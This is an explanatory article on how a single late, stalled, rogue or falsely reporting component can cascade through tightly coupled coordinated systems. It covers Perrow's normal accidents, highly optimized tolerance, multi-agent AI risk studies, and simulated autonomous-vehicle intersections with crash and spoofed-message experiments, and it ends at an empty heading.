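# How One Misbehaving Component Can Disrupt Tightly Coordinated AI Systems

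## How efficient coordination uses up the margin for error

Many automated systems consist of separate machines or programs whose actions have to fit together. Warehouse robots share aisles, robotaxis share streets and a dispatch service, and software agents built on language models pass work to one another. Each agent can act on its own and react to the others, or a *coordinator* can fit their actions into one plan. A coordinator is a program or organisation that plans or approves the actions of many agents together. A joint plan usually gets more work out of the same space, time or equipment, but it tends to leave less spare to absorb the error when one machine stops, runs late or reports something false.

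*Slack*, or a buffer, is the time, space, capacity or money that normal operation leaves unused. A driver who stays two seconds behind the car in front is keeping slack. The driver needs some of that gap because they don't know what the car ahead is about to do, and some because it may do something nobody intended. If a coordinator plans both cars' movements, errors are still possible, but it is tempting to remove the whole gap because the cars' plans are now known.

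The arithmetic of planning pushes the same way. Suppose a planning program chooses the margin *m* between vehicles that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost = *c* × *m* + *p* × *H*(*m*)

Here *c* is the cost of a second of idle time, *p* is the chance that a vehicle departs from the plan, and *H*(*m*) is the harm that follows when it does. A wider margin adds idle time but reduces the harm, so the best *m* is usually above zero. Designers can measure *c* every day, but they often have little data on *p* because departures from the plan are rare. If they leave out the second term, the program will correctly minimize what remains by setting the margin to zero, or to whatever minimum some other rule imposes. Designers don't have to leave the term out, and the formal methods for sizing buffers discussed in a later section include it.

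### Deviations and how they spread

A *deviation* is any departure by one component from what the others expect. At a crossing, a vehicle can stop in the middle, arrive late, do the wrong thing (such as entering before its turn) or send a false message (such as a report that it has cleared the crossing). Slack helps much more with some of these than with others. Spare time absorbs a delay, but it only postpones the trouble if a vehicle has stopped for good, in which case the others need another route. A vehicle that enters out of turn may leave the rest no time to use whatever gap they have. After a false message, every other vehicle may behave exactly as planned and still hit the one in the way, so the useful protection is an independent check, such as a camera over the crossing. A component that behaves arbitrarily, and may tell different parts of the system different things, has what computer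 scientists call a *Byzantine fault*.

The coordinator can also be the faulty part. If it assigns two vehicles to the same second, they collide even though both followed their instructions. Taking one vehicle off the road does not help, since the coordinator may give the next pair the same instructions. The coordinator, like a common clock or radio network, is a *shared dependency*: a service, program or setting that many components rely on, so that its failure affects them all at once. In a *cascade*, by contrast, each failure causes the next, so someone can in principle stop it before it reaches every component.

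A system is *tightly coupled* when one part's error reaches other parts before anyone can step in. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a tightly coupled system as highly interdependent, so that a change in one part can rapidly affect many others, whereas a loosely coupled system can absorb a failure without losing its stability. Coupling in the first sense depends on who or what might step in. If an error takes ten seconds to pass from one robot to another, a control program has plenty of time to respond, but a human supervisor with forty screens has very little.

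A component's *fallback* is what it does by itself when the plan, the coordinator or the connection fails. A vehicle's usual fallback is to brake and wait. This also requires slack, because a vehicle can brake safely only if it has room. The stop is also a new deviation for the vehicles behind it.

### One late vehicle at a crossing point

Shrinking the margin between vehicles lets more of them through. In an invented example, vehicles pass a single point one at a time, and each occupies it for 1 second. With a margin of 1 second after each vehicle, one enters every 2 seconds and 1,800 cross in an hour. With a margin of 0.2 seconds, one enters every 1.2 seconds and 3,000 cross, which is two-thirds more.

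Now one vehicle arrives 4 seconds late, and those behind it wait and keep their order. Each gap reduces the delay by one margin, so follower number *k* is late by max(0, 4 − *k* × margin) seconds. With the small margin, the first follower is 3.8 seconds late, the second 3.6, and so on until the twentieth crosses on time. With the large margin, only three followers are late, by 3, 2 and 1 seconds.

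| | 0.2-second margin | 1-second margin |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per hour | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Followers delayed | 19 | 3 |
| Total delay, counting the first vehicle | 42 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time from the missed slot until a vehicle is punctual again | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |

When the lateness *D* is a whole multiple of the margin *m*, the total delay is *D*²/(2*m*) + *D*/2. Because *D* is squared, doubling the first vehicle's lateness from 4 to 8 seconds almost quadruples the total delay under the small margin, to 164 seconds. A system can therefore absorb small delays for years and still handle a long one badly.

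All this assumes that the followers can wait. Suppose they cannot, because they are moving too fast to stop and enter at the planned moment regardless. A vehicle that is half a second late now occupies the point from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Under the tight plan the next vehicle arrives at 1.2 seconds and hits it. Under the loose plan the next one arrives at 2 seconds and nothing happens. A vehicle that is 4 seconds late hits another under either plan, and the wreck stays where it is. If vehicles need 5 seconds' warning to stop, four more run into the wreck under the tight plan and two more under the loose one, which makes pile-ups of six vehicles and four. So among followers that can wait, the margin mainly limits how far a disruption travels, while among followers that cannot, it also decides which deviations become crashes in the first place. (The section on road junctions describes a crash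 experiment.)

A fair comparison of the two plans uses expected harm, which is the frequency of each kind of failure times its size, added up over all kinds. Suppose one vehicle in a thousand is 4 seconds late. The tight plan then has 3 late vehicles an hour, each causing 42 seconds of delay, for a total of 126 seconds. The loose plan has 1.8 an hour, each causing 10 seconds, for a total of 18. The tight plan causes seven times the delay, but this averages only about 0.04 seconds for each of its 3,000 vehicles, and 1,200 more vehicles get across each hour. If there is enough traffic to use the extra places and waiting is the only harm, there is a strong case for the tight plan.

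Coordination may also make deviations rarer, for example by replacing hesitant human drivers with well-maintained machines. The tight plan causes less delay per vehicle than the loose one if its vehicles are late less than 10/42 (roughly a quarter) as often. If failures cause collisions, however, the harm is measured in injuries instead of seconds, and multiplying frequency by size can favor the loose plan. A system with rarer but larger failures may therefore be better or worse overall, and neither one spectacular breakdown nor a long period without failures is enough to show which. Counting the affected vehicles can also understate the size of a large failure. A single failure that strands a thousand vehicles is often worse than a thousand failures that strand one each, because a city has a limited number of tow trucks.

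### Perrow's normal accidents, and the objection to them

Such worries are much older than AI agents. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow published a theory of accidents that grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He later summarised it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*.

Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a "linear" system, such as an assembly line, people can see and follow the consequences of a failure. In a "complex" one, separate failures can combine in ways no designer anticipated. A system is tightly coupled when work cannot wait, the order of steps cannot change, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so a fault is easy to understand but impossible to isolate. A university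 is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small failures there will sooner or later combine and spread faster than the operators can make sense of them. He called this a system accident, which may be very rare but is "normal" because no amount of effort rules it out.

Three Mile Island was his model case. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any one of these failures easily, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

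Perrow wrote that tight coupling may be necessary for the most economical operation and the highest throughput. He contrasted Canada's CANDU reactors, reportedly more forgiving and far less efficient, with the designs that American utilities scaled up from naval ones. He also described a dilemma about who should make decisions when a system is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, because things move fast and only the top level can see the whole system, but complexity calls for local control, because only the people near a small, odd failure can work out what it is. He saw no clear way out short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. The same problem arises in a warehouse where a central program tracks every robot but only one robot's sensors detect a spill on the floor.

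Perrow's account of coupling applies directly to a single misbehaving component, but his claim that accidents are inevitable needs a separate argument in each case. He made that claim about system accidents, which require several interacting failures. He distinguished these from the far more common component-failure accidents, which he thought people could prevent and among which he counted Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. One stalled robot that blocks a hundred others resembles his example of a dam more than his example of a reactor, because the fault is easy to understand and spreads through tight coupling.

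The main objection to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run hazardous operations with few disasters. They attributed this record to technical expertise, attention to small problems, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning. If they were right, an organisation can tolerate tight coupling if its people behave well enough.

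Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) reviewed the evidence on both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and found neither side satisfactory. Perrow's chart classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and airliners had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining, which was low on the chart, had always been dangerous. Perrow himself had conceded that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

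They argued, in reply to the high-reliability researchers, that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it mattered. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can also delay or divert planes. Perrow, too, thought air traffic control had become less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. His opponents' favourite example therefore has plenty of slack. It counts against the idea that dangerous work must end in disaster, but it is poor evidence that training and good habits can replace slack.

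Perrow cited Scott Sagan, who had tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Leveson and colleagues replied that one could read those near misses as luck or as proof of robust defences. They concluded that risk depends on the particular design, since engineers usually have some control over how tightly they couple the parts. They added that engineers do not simply loosen everything because loose designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. Dulac and colleagues were more hopeful, and held that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. The two statements are compatible, but measurement is needed to determine how much performance is lost by adding a given buffer.

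Adding spare parts is an alternative to adding slack. The high-reliability researchers listed extensive use of backups among the traits that limit accidents. Perrow doubted this because spares make a system more complex and encourage people to take risks, and on this point Leveson and her colleagues agreed with him. *Challenger* had a second O-ring (a rubber seal) behind the first in its booster joints. Leveson and her colleagues note that the failure of the first led to the failure of the second, and that confidence in the spare had helped persuade managers to launch in the cold. Backups work best when failures are independent. The same limit applies to the N-1 rule for electricity grids, which requires the system to keep working after the loss of any single element.

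### Tuned against the expected fire

Perrow worked from case histories. The physicist J. M. Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle reached a related conclusion from a mathematical toy. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998), considered a forest on a square grid, 32 cells by 32 in their numerical examples, where each cell holds a tree or stands empty. A spark lands on one cell. If there is a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the density of trees planted minus the average fraction that burns:

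*Y* = *ρ* − ⟨*f*⟩

When trees are planted at random, the yield rises with density only up to a critical point. Beyond it, most trees form one connected mass that a single spark can burn. A designer who knows where sparks are likely to fall can choose which cells to leave empty as firebreaks. The best layouts put most of the firebreaks in the risky regions, dividing the trees there into small stands, and few in the safe regions, where large stands grow. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each in the spot that most improved the expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9 at densities where a random forest would burn almost completely.

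In this model the firebreaks are the slack, and the designer has cut them down to what the expected sparks require, which creates new weaknesses. If a tree grows in a single cell of a firebreak, fire can spread through it into the next stand. If sparks begin to fall evenly over the whole forest, they start landing in the large stands, and in a forest designed for a bell-shaped pattern of sparks, large fires then become more common than small ones. A random forest has neither problem, since moving a few of its trees has little effect. Carlson and Doyle call this condition "highly optimized tolerance", meaning that the system is robust to the shocks it was designed for but hypersensitive to design flaws and to other shocks.

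Optimizing still has benefits. At the same density, expected fires are much smaller in the designed forest than in the random one. This comparison has the same form as the one at the crossing point, and the designed forest does better as long as the assumptions about sparks hold. Carlson and Doyle also mention the usual engineering remedy of backing off from the peak yield and keeping more firebreak than the expected sparks justify.

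It is less clear how far the model applies to real systems. Carlson and Doyle, who invented it, wrote that it was "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". The designed forests produce a power law of fire sizes, meaning that large fires are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. Carlson and Doyle offered this as an explanation for similar patterns in power cuts and other disasters. *Re-inventing Willis* (2006) objects that a later, generalised version of their model gets its power law only by assuming other power laws at the start. This weakens the claim to explain the statistics, but it doesn't affect the point about the leaking firebreak, and Carlson and Doyle had themselves called the power law the least important of the four features they listed.

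Later work supports the same conclusion. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives analytical and numerical evidence of a trade-off in large networks with linear dynamics, where effects are proportional to causes. No such network can be both as robust as possible to changes in its own connections and as efficient as possible in responding to outside signals. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues that engineered systems become complex mainly because people add mechanisms to make them robust, and that this complexity can itself make them fragile. The newly installed safety device at Three Mile Island is an example.

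### Groups of AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied such concerns to AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sorted failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Two of the risk factors they listed resemble tight coupling: errors that spread from agent to agent through a network, and feedback loops between agents that act faster than their human overseers can.

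In one of their experiments, errors built up without any faulty agent. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, answering the questions from the new text after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but errors build up this way whenever each step loses a little information and nobody goes back to the original. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same process in working systems, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and human operators have trouble spotting the resulting chain of errors.

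In another experiment, two copies of GPT-3.5 controlled simulated cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Hammond and colleagues had trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each car followed a good rule and deviated only from the convention the other was trained on.

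That result suggests making all agents alike, but similarity also carries risk. Many agents run on a few *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Such a model is a shared dependency, so a flaw in it can appear in every agent that uses it at the same moment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines "strong coupling" by closeness and similarity, since agents that are too much alike pass on bad behaviour faster. Because agents that differ may clash over conventions while similar ones may fail together, a designer has to decide what to standardise. It makes sense to standardise conventions such as rules of the road, but not the software that checks for errors.

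Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the risks they listed had not yet emerged, and that the groups of agents then in use were few and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. For safety-critical systems, they wanted designs that fail gradually rather than in a sudden cascade. They suggested forced pauses when behaviour leaves set limits, caps on how many agents may interact at once, and gradual release of model updates. Each of these measures restores some margin for error but gives up some of the speed or scale that people coordinate agents to achieve.

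## Road junctions without traffic lights

A junction can work without traffic lights if computers drive all the cars. A roadside program assigns each car a time to cross, so streams of traffic from different directions can pass through each other without stopping. This is the crossing-point example from the previous section, but with many crossing points at once. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, designed an early and influential system like this. They then simulated crashes in it to see how far the damage would spread.

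### How a car reserves its path

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe two kinds of program. A *driver agent* controls each car, and an *intersection manager* at each junction decides which cars may enter. The manager is the coordinator. It divides the junction into a grid of tiles and handles requests in the order they arrive:

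1. An approaching car sends a request with its size and performance, its expected arrival time and speed, and the direction in which it wants to leave.
2. The manager simulates the car's path across the grid and works out which tiles the car would occupy at each moment.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles at the same moment, the manager rejects the request, and the car has to ask again.
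4. If the tiles are free, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation with the conditions the car must keep to.
5. The car crosses as agreed, or cancels if it finds that it can't. No car may enter without a reservation.

A reservation takes effect as soon as the manager sends the confirmation. If that message gets lost, the tiles stand empty and the car waits outside, which causes a delay but not a crash. The manager also allows for small errors in steering and positioning by treating every car as larger than it is. A designer who knows the largest likely positioning error can widen this buffer to match. Dresner and Stone say that no reasonable buffer can cover a burst tyre or failed brakes.

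Au, Fok and colleagues, including Stone, claimed in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (2012) that delay at these junctions is two orders of magnitude lower than at junctions with traffic lights or stop signs. In *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (2016), Tachet, Santi and colleagues analysed junctions that assign slots to cars, as in air traffic. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, in *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025), cite its main result, that such a junction can have double the capacity of one with lights. Paolo Santi told MIT News that the gain comes from a steadier flow at a middle speed, not from cars going faster.

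A recent simulation found a smaller benefit. Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026), in *LIDSA*, used a version of Dresner and Stone's system as a benchmark for their own design. At a four-way junction with one lane on each approach and medium traffic, the benchmark system let 1,733 cars through in an hour, 22% more than the 1,417 for lights on a fixed cycle. The average delay was 87 seconds, compared with 204 for the lights. The gain evidently depends a good deal on the layout, the traffic and the version of the protocol.

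No junction of this kind appears to operate on a public road, so the evidence in this section comes from calculations and simulations, apart from one test with two model cars. One likely reason is that people still drive. Dresner and Stone designed a version that keeps the lights for human drivers and fits automated cars in around them, but it has little advantage over ordinary lights once a significant number of people are driving, and the full gain requires nearly every car to be automated.

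### Why the cars disregard their own sensors

On an open road, an automated car brakes when its sensors detect another car about to cross its path. At a busy reservation junction, they would detect this constantly, because the manager sends cars past each other with very small margins. Dresner and Stone call these "extremely close calls". If cars braked each time, they would miss their reservations and traffic would jam. The driver agent therefore ignores any vehicle it senses in the junction, assuming that the near miss is planned.

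This arrangement removes an independent check and makes every approaching car depend on the same plan. If a car breaks down on a tile that the plan shows as free, the next car drives into it, even though its sensors have detected the obstacle.

Dresner and Stone added a response to crashes. When the manager registers one, it stops granting reservations. It can't revoke those already granted, so it also broadcasts an alarm indicating only that something is wrong. A car that receives the alarm starts acting on its sensor readings again and, if it is still outside the junction, stays out. Cars already inside brake only if they detect an imminent collision, because stopping a car that would have got clear would create another obstacle.

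### The 2008 crash experiment

To measure the effect of these precautions, Dresner and Stone picked a random point in a simulated junction and, in effect, drew one horizontal and one vertical line through it. The first car to cross either line stopped immediately and stayed there. Any car that touched a crashed car crashed too. The simulator ran for another 60 seconds and counted the cars involved. Dresner and Stone averaged these counts over many runs.

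Dresner and Stone tried roads with three to six lanes in each of the four directions and reported the results for three and six. Seventy percent of the cars went straight on, 15% turned left and 15% turned right. In total, five cars a second arrived at the three-lane junction and ten a second at the six-lane one. These rates were close to the most the junctions could handle, and Dresner and Stone chose them because a full junction should produce the worst pile-ups. They also ran a mixed version in which simulated people drove 5% of the cars.

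The table gives the average number of cars in an incident, including the one that the simulator stopped on purpose.

| | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 3 lanes, 5% human | 6 lanes, 5% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures off | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| No new reservations, no car receives the alarm | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| No new reservations, 60% receive the alarm | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
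| No new reservations, all receive the alarm | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

With the measures off, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the junction and extended beyond it. At three lanes the count levelled off after about 50 seconds because there was no room left. At six lanes cars were still colliding when the minute ended, so 90.9 understates the final size of the pile-up. With the measures on, no collision happened more than 15 seconds after the first.

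Most of the improvement came when the manager stopped granting new reservations. That step alone cut the six-lane figure from 90.9 to 3.23, although every car that already held a reservation still drove in without being warned. Reservations cover only a short time ahead, so after about three seconds the first cars without one were stopping short of the junction. Dresner and Stone also added up the squares of the speeds at which cars crashed, as a rough measure of the damage. This total fell more than 25-fold without the alarm, and by half again when every car received it.

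The refusal doesn't slow traffic on an ordinary day, since it adds no space between cars. It does rely on slack on the approach, where cars need enough road to stop. In terms of the crossing-point example, it lets most of the followers wait when they otherwise could not.

The safer-looking results in the columns with human drivers can't be compared fairly with the fully automated ones, because Dresner and Stone ran the tests with human drivers at a third of the traffic, the most such a junction can handle. About 600 cars would arrive at the fully automated six-lane junction in a minute, and 90.9 is 15% of them. About 200 would arrive at the mixed one, and 49.3 is roughly 25% of them. Dresner and Stone suggest that the mixed junction did better because it leaves wider margins and because the simulated people did not enter without looking. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment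 cannot separate them from the effect of lighter traffic.

### Would such a junction be safer overall?

Dresner and Stone argue that automation would reduce the number of crashed cars even if each accident involved more of them. They take their worst result with the measures on, 3.23 cars per accident, and assume that an accident today involves only one. If each accident involves *k* times as many cars, the frequency of accidents must fall by 1 − 1/*k* to keep the number of crashed cars the same. For 3.23 this is 69%, which they round to 70%. They cite a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration that attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error. If automation removed all of those and changed nothing else, the remaining 5% would each involve 3.23 cars, and the number of crashed cars would drop by more than 80%.

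The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for the junction without its safety measures.

| | Cars per incident | Fall in accidents needed to break even | Crashed cars compared with today if 95% of accidents disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lanes, measures off | 90.9 | 98.9% | 4.5 times as many |
| 3 lanes, measures off | 27.9 | 96.4% | 1.4 times as many |
| 6 lanes, no alarm received | 3.23 | 69% | 0.16 times as many |
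| 6 lanes, alarm received by all | 1.77 | 44% | 0.09 times as many |

Even perfect automated drivers would not make the unprotected junction safer than today's junctions. The same efficient junction can be much safer than ordinary traffic or several times more dangerous, depending on the manager's rule for responding to a crash.

Some of Dresner and Stone's assumptions count against their own system. They tested it in heavy traffic, and many accidents today involve more than one car. If the average were two cars per accident, accidents would have to fall by only 38%. The 95% figure is weaker support. It comes from traffic with human drivers, so it leaves out the software faults and communication failures that automation introduces. A computer also might not have avoided every accident blamed on the driver.

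The experiment also covered only one kind of deviation, a car that stops dead. Dresner and Stone said they would also like to test locked steering, a burst tyre, a jammed accelerator and disabled brakes. A runaway car might hit several others in different parts of the junction before stopping.

The simulated manager was also notified of every crash immediately. At the six-lane junction, each second of delay in notifying it would let in about ten more cars. A real car could send a signal from a sensor like the one that fires an airbag, but a car that loses power without crashing wouldn't trigger that sensor. The manager would then have to detect the car with cameras, which Dresner and Stone expect to be much slower.

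### Escape routes reserved in advance

Refusing new reservations does not help cars that are already in the junction or too close to stop. Au and colleagues give the example of a car that loses power in the middle of the junction. A slow vehicle blocks the car behind it from swerving right, so that car crashes whatever it does. Two drivers who swerve without consulting each other may also collide. Au and colleagues conclude that the manager has to set aside room to escape before it lets a car in.

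Their manager first simulates the requested path, as usual. It then simulates each failure on a list, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every moment of the crossing. For each case it looks for an evasion plan that covers all the cars that are inside the junction or can no longer stop outside it. The plan tells each car either to carry on or to brake as hard as possible while steering in one of seven directions, up to 60 degrees to either side. The manager admits the new car only if it finds a plan for every listed failure, allowing for some delay in detecting the failure, and if the tiles those plans need are available. Several plans can share a tile because the manager would carry out only one of them.

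Once a plan is under way, it should prevent any collision among cars that have not yet collided. A car very close behind the failed one may still hit it before the plan starts.

The empty escape routes provide slack, but to keep them empty the manager rejects cars that could have crossed safely if nothing had gone wrong. Those cars must send new requests until the manager finds a plan. Each failure added to the list adds a condition that every request must meet. Au and colleagues did not measure how many more requests their manager rejects, and they left the trade-off between efficiency and the number of failures covered to future work.

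The amount of computing needed also grows quickly with the number of cars. Each car has eight possible instructions, so five cars have 32,768 combinations and ten have over a billion. The search stops at the first safe plan, and Au and colleagues expect few cars to be in the junction at once. But a manager that runs out of time would presumably have to reject the request.

No list can cover every failure. The manager can plan only for failures whose effect on a car's motion it can predict, and Au and colleagues assumed that two failures never happen at nearly the same time. They saw no obvious way to prevent collisions in general "unless only one vehicle is allowed in the intersection at a time", which would remove most of the benefit of coordination. Their cars fall back on swerving at the last second when a failure isn't on the list.

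In a test of the idea, two model cars approached a small junction at right angles, and the first car's motor cut out halfway across. Without an evasion plan, the second car ran into it, but when the manager had a plan, the second car turned left and missed. The plan works in this simplest case, but a test with two cars cannot show how much the reserved space would slow real traffic.

### What a guarantee costs in traffic

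The cost depends very much on the kind of error. Small errors with a known limit are cheap to absorb, as a formula from Liu, Nicolai-Scanio and colleagues (2020), in *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections*, makes clear. They considered a junction where messages arrive late and cars don't hold exactly the speed they are given. Under certain conditions on the cars' spacing and acceleration, the number of cars that can safely cross per second is at least

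*F* = *v* / (2*ε*(*θ* + *δ*) + *hv*)

Here *v* is the top speed, *ε* is the largest error in a car's speed, *θ* is the message delay, *δ* is the time between instructions, and *h* is the minimum time between cars from different directions. The controller can predict a car's position only to within a stretch of road 2*ε*(*θ* + *δ*) long.

Suppose the top speed is 15 metres a second, the minimum gap is one second, and instructions go out every second with a delay of a tenth of a second. If cars held their speed perfectly, 3,600 an hour could cross. Speed errors of up to half a metre a second reduce the guaranteed number by 7%, to 3,354, and errors of up to two metres a second reduce it by 23%, to 2,784.

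Protecting against a car that ignores its instructions altogether reduces traffic flow far more. Dedinsky (2019), in *R2IM*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, measured both the safety gained and the traffic lost. Her design adds roadside sensors that track the cars independently of what they report. It also keeps any two cars far enough apart that if one goes rogue, by accelerating or slowing down out of control, the other can always stop in time or get clear.

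Her simulated cars had a top speed of 20 metres a second and could brake at 8 metres per second squared, so they needed 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A car closer than that to the junction is committed to crossing. Covering those 25 metres and the 12-metre width of the junction takes 1.85 seconds at top speed. A rogue car at top speed also covers 37 metres in that time, so the manager must keep any car on a conflicting path at least 37 metres from the junction when the first car becomes committed, and further away if the sensors take time to detect the problem. If the first car crosses at 5 metres a second, it needs 7.4 seconds, and the distance rises to 148 metres.

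Dedinsky compared this design with an earlier one from the same university that handles small errors but not rogue cars. She simulated a million encounters in which the first car slowed uncontrollably and a million in which the second accelerated. The earlier design had 159,336 crashes in the first set and 38,331 in the second, while hers had none in either.

In a separate test with 50 cars and one lane in each direction, the flow out of the earlier junction levelled off at about 0.2 cars per lane per second, or 720 an hour. The flow out of hers levelled off at about 0.05, or 180 an hour, so the guarantee reduced capacity by three-quarters.

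Four lanes at 180 cars an hour each carry 720 in total. In Lakas and colleagues' comparison, simulated traffic lights let through about 1,400 an hour at a junction of the same shape. The two simulators differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that full protection against one rogue car could reduce traffic flow by more than removing the lights increases it. Ordinary lights don't offer that protection, though, since a driver who runs a red light can hit someone.

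Her results depend on strong assumptions. The simulated sensors detected every rogue car, and the crash tests involved only two cars. Dedinsky argues that two are enough because a rogue car can only be too fast or too slow. This covers the first collision but not a pile-up. The crash counts also apply only to encounters in which a car has already gone rogue, while every car has to keep the wide spacing all day. Whether the wide spacing is worthwhile depends on how often cars go rogue (the probability *p* in the previous section's equation), which her simulations don't estimate.

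*Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a junction manager that lets designers adjust how much each car's movement can vary. The manager reserves a corridor for each car, meaning a range of positions at each moment, instead of a single path. While the car crosses, the manager sends it the highest and lowest acceleration that will keep it inside the corridor. These limits act as a *safety filter*, and the car can drive freely within them. The designer sets the length of the time window in which the car must leave the junction. A long window tolerates more variation but blocks other cars, and one that is too short may leave no possible path.

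They tested the filter with two and three simulated cars. In the three-car tests, which used a two-second window, computing each corridor took about 1.2 to 2.6 seconds, and computing each set of limits took under two thousandths of a second on average. The method is therefore fast enough to be practical, but the tests don't measure how much a longer window reduces traffic flow. The guarantee holds only for cars that can obey the limits, so a car with no brakes will leave its corridor.

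Of the studies described here, only Dedinsky's compares the number of crashes avoided with a measured loss of traffic. Liu and colleagues give a formula for a narrower class of errors. Dresner and Stone measured the crashes in detail but did not vary the width of their buffers.

### People on foot

Pedestrians don't send requests or hold reservations. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos knew of no earlier study of people stepping out unexpectedly at junctions without lights, though 16% of pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2022 happened at intersections.

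In this design, the cars keep using their sensors. A car that detects a pedestrian enters an emergency mode, braking and steering to stay out of an area around the person. All the other cars then recalculate their paths. In one simulation, a pedestrian walks out from behind an obstacle 18 metres in front of a car. The car slows to 2.8 metres a second and steers around the person, while two cars in the neighbouring lanes slow towards 6 metres a second. The pedestrian is off the road 2.4 seconds later, and the cars plan new paths and speed up.

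The cars have time for this because they keep well apart. When one car reaches a point where two paths cross, any car on the other path must be at least 1.5 metres plus 1.8 seconds of travel away. At 10 metres a second, that is 19.5 metres, close to the two-second gap a careful human driver leaves. Tighter scheduling would let more cars through. The design assumes that messages arrive without noticeable delay and that the cars follow their planned speeds accurately.

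### False messages

Reservation systems depend on what cars report about themselves. A car with a faulty sensor or a hostile owner may report a false position or speed, and a hacker may report a car that doesn't exist. These false reports are Byzantine faults. Digital signatures give only partial protection, since they prove who sent a message but not that it is true.

Dedinsky considered what happens when the manager receives a request for a car that does not exist. In the earlier design, the manager would reserve time for the car, which slows real traffic. In Dedinsky's design, the roadside sensors find no car on the road, so the manager ignores the request.

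In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) studied false messages in ordinary simulated traffic rather than at a reservation junction. Of 1,870 vehicles, 374 sent false information, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. While those 150 cars were adjusting their speed, the simulator switched off their usual check that the speed was safe. Like Dresner and Stone's cars, they acted on the information they were given without checking it against the road.

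The simulated hour had 66 collisions without any attack and 105 when the attackers sent false speeds and related data. Only 17 of the 105 involved a car that was acting on a false message at the time. Four other kinds of attack produced slightly fewer collisions than no attack, so small differences in the totals mean little. Gaber and colleagues also ran only one traffic scenario, with one set of random numbers.

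The individual cases are better evidence. In one, a stationary car reported that it was travelling at 46 metres a second, or about 166 kilometres an hour. The car behind sped up and hit it two seconds later. In another, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a second car moved off in response. The second car then accurately reported its own movement, which led a third car to move off. Checking the accuracy of each message would not have flagged the one that the third car acted on.

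False data can cause a crash or only a delay, depending on the direction of the error. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine cars in a single lane and fed false data to the fifth. When the data placed the cars ahead 80 metres further away than they were, the fifth car ran into the fourth. When the data showed them moving at a tenth of their real speed, the only result was a delay of about four seconds for the car behind. The researchers assumed that the attacker had also disabled the car's own sensors. A car with working sensors can reasonably slow down on a message alone but should confirm the road is clear before it speeds up, though an attacker could still cause needless stops.

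### A language model as the coordinator

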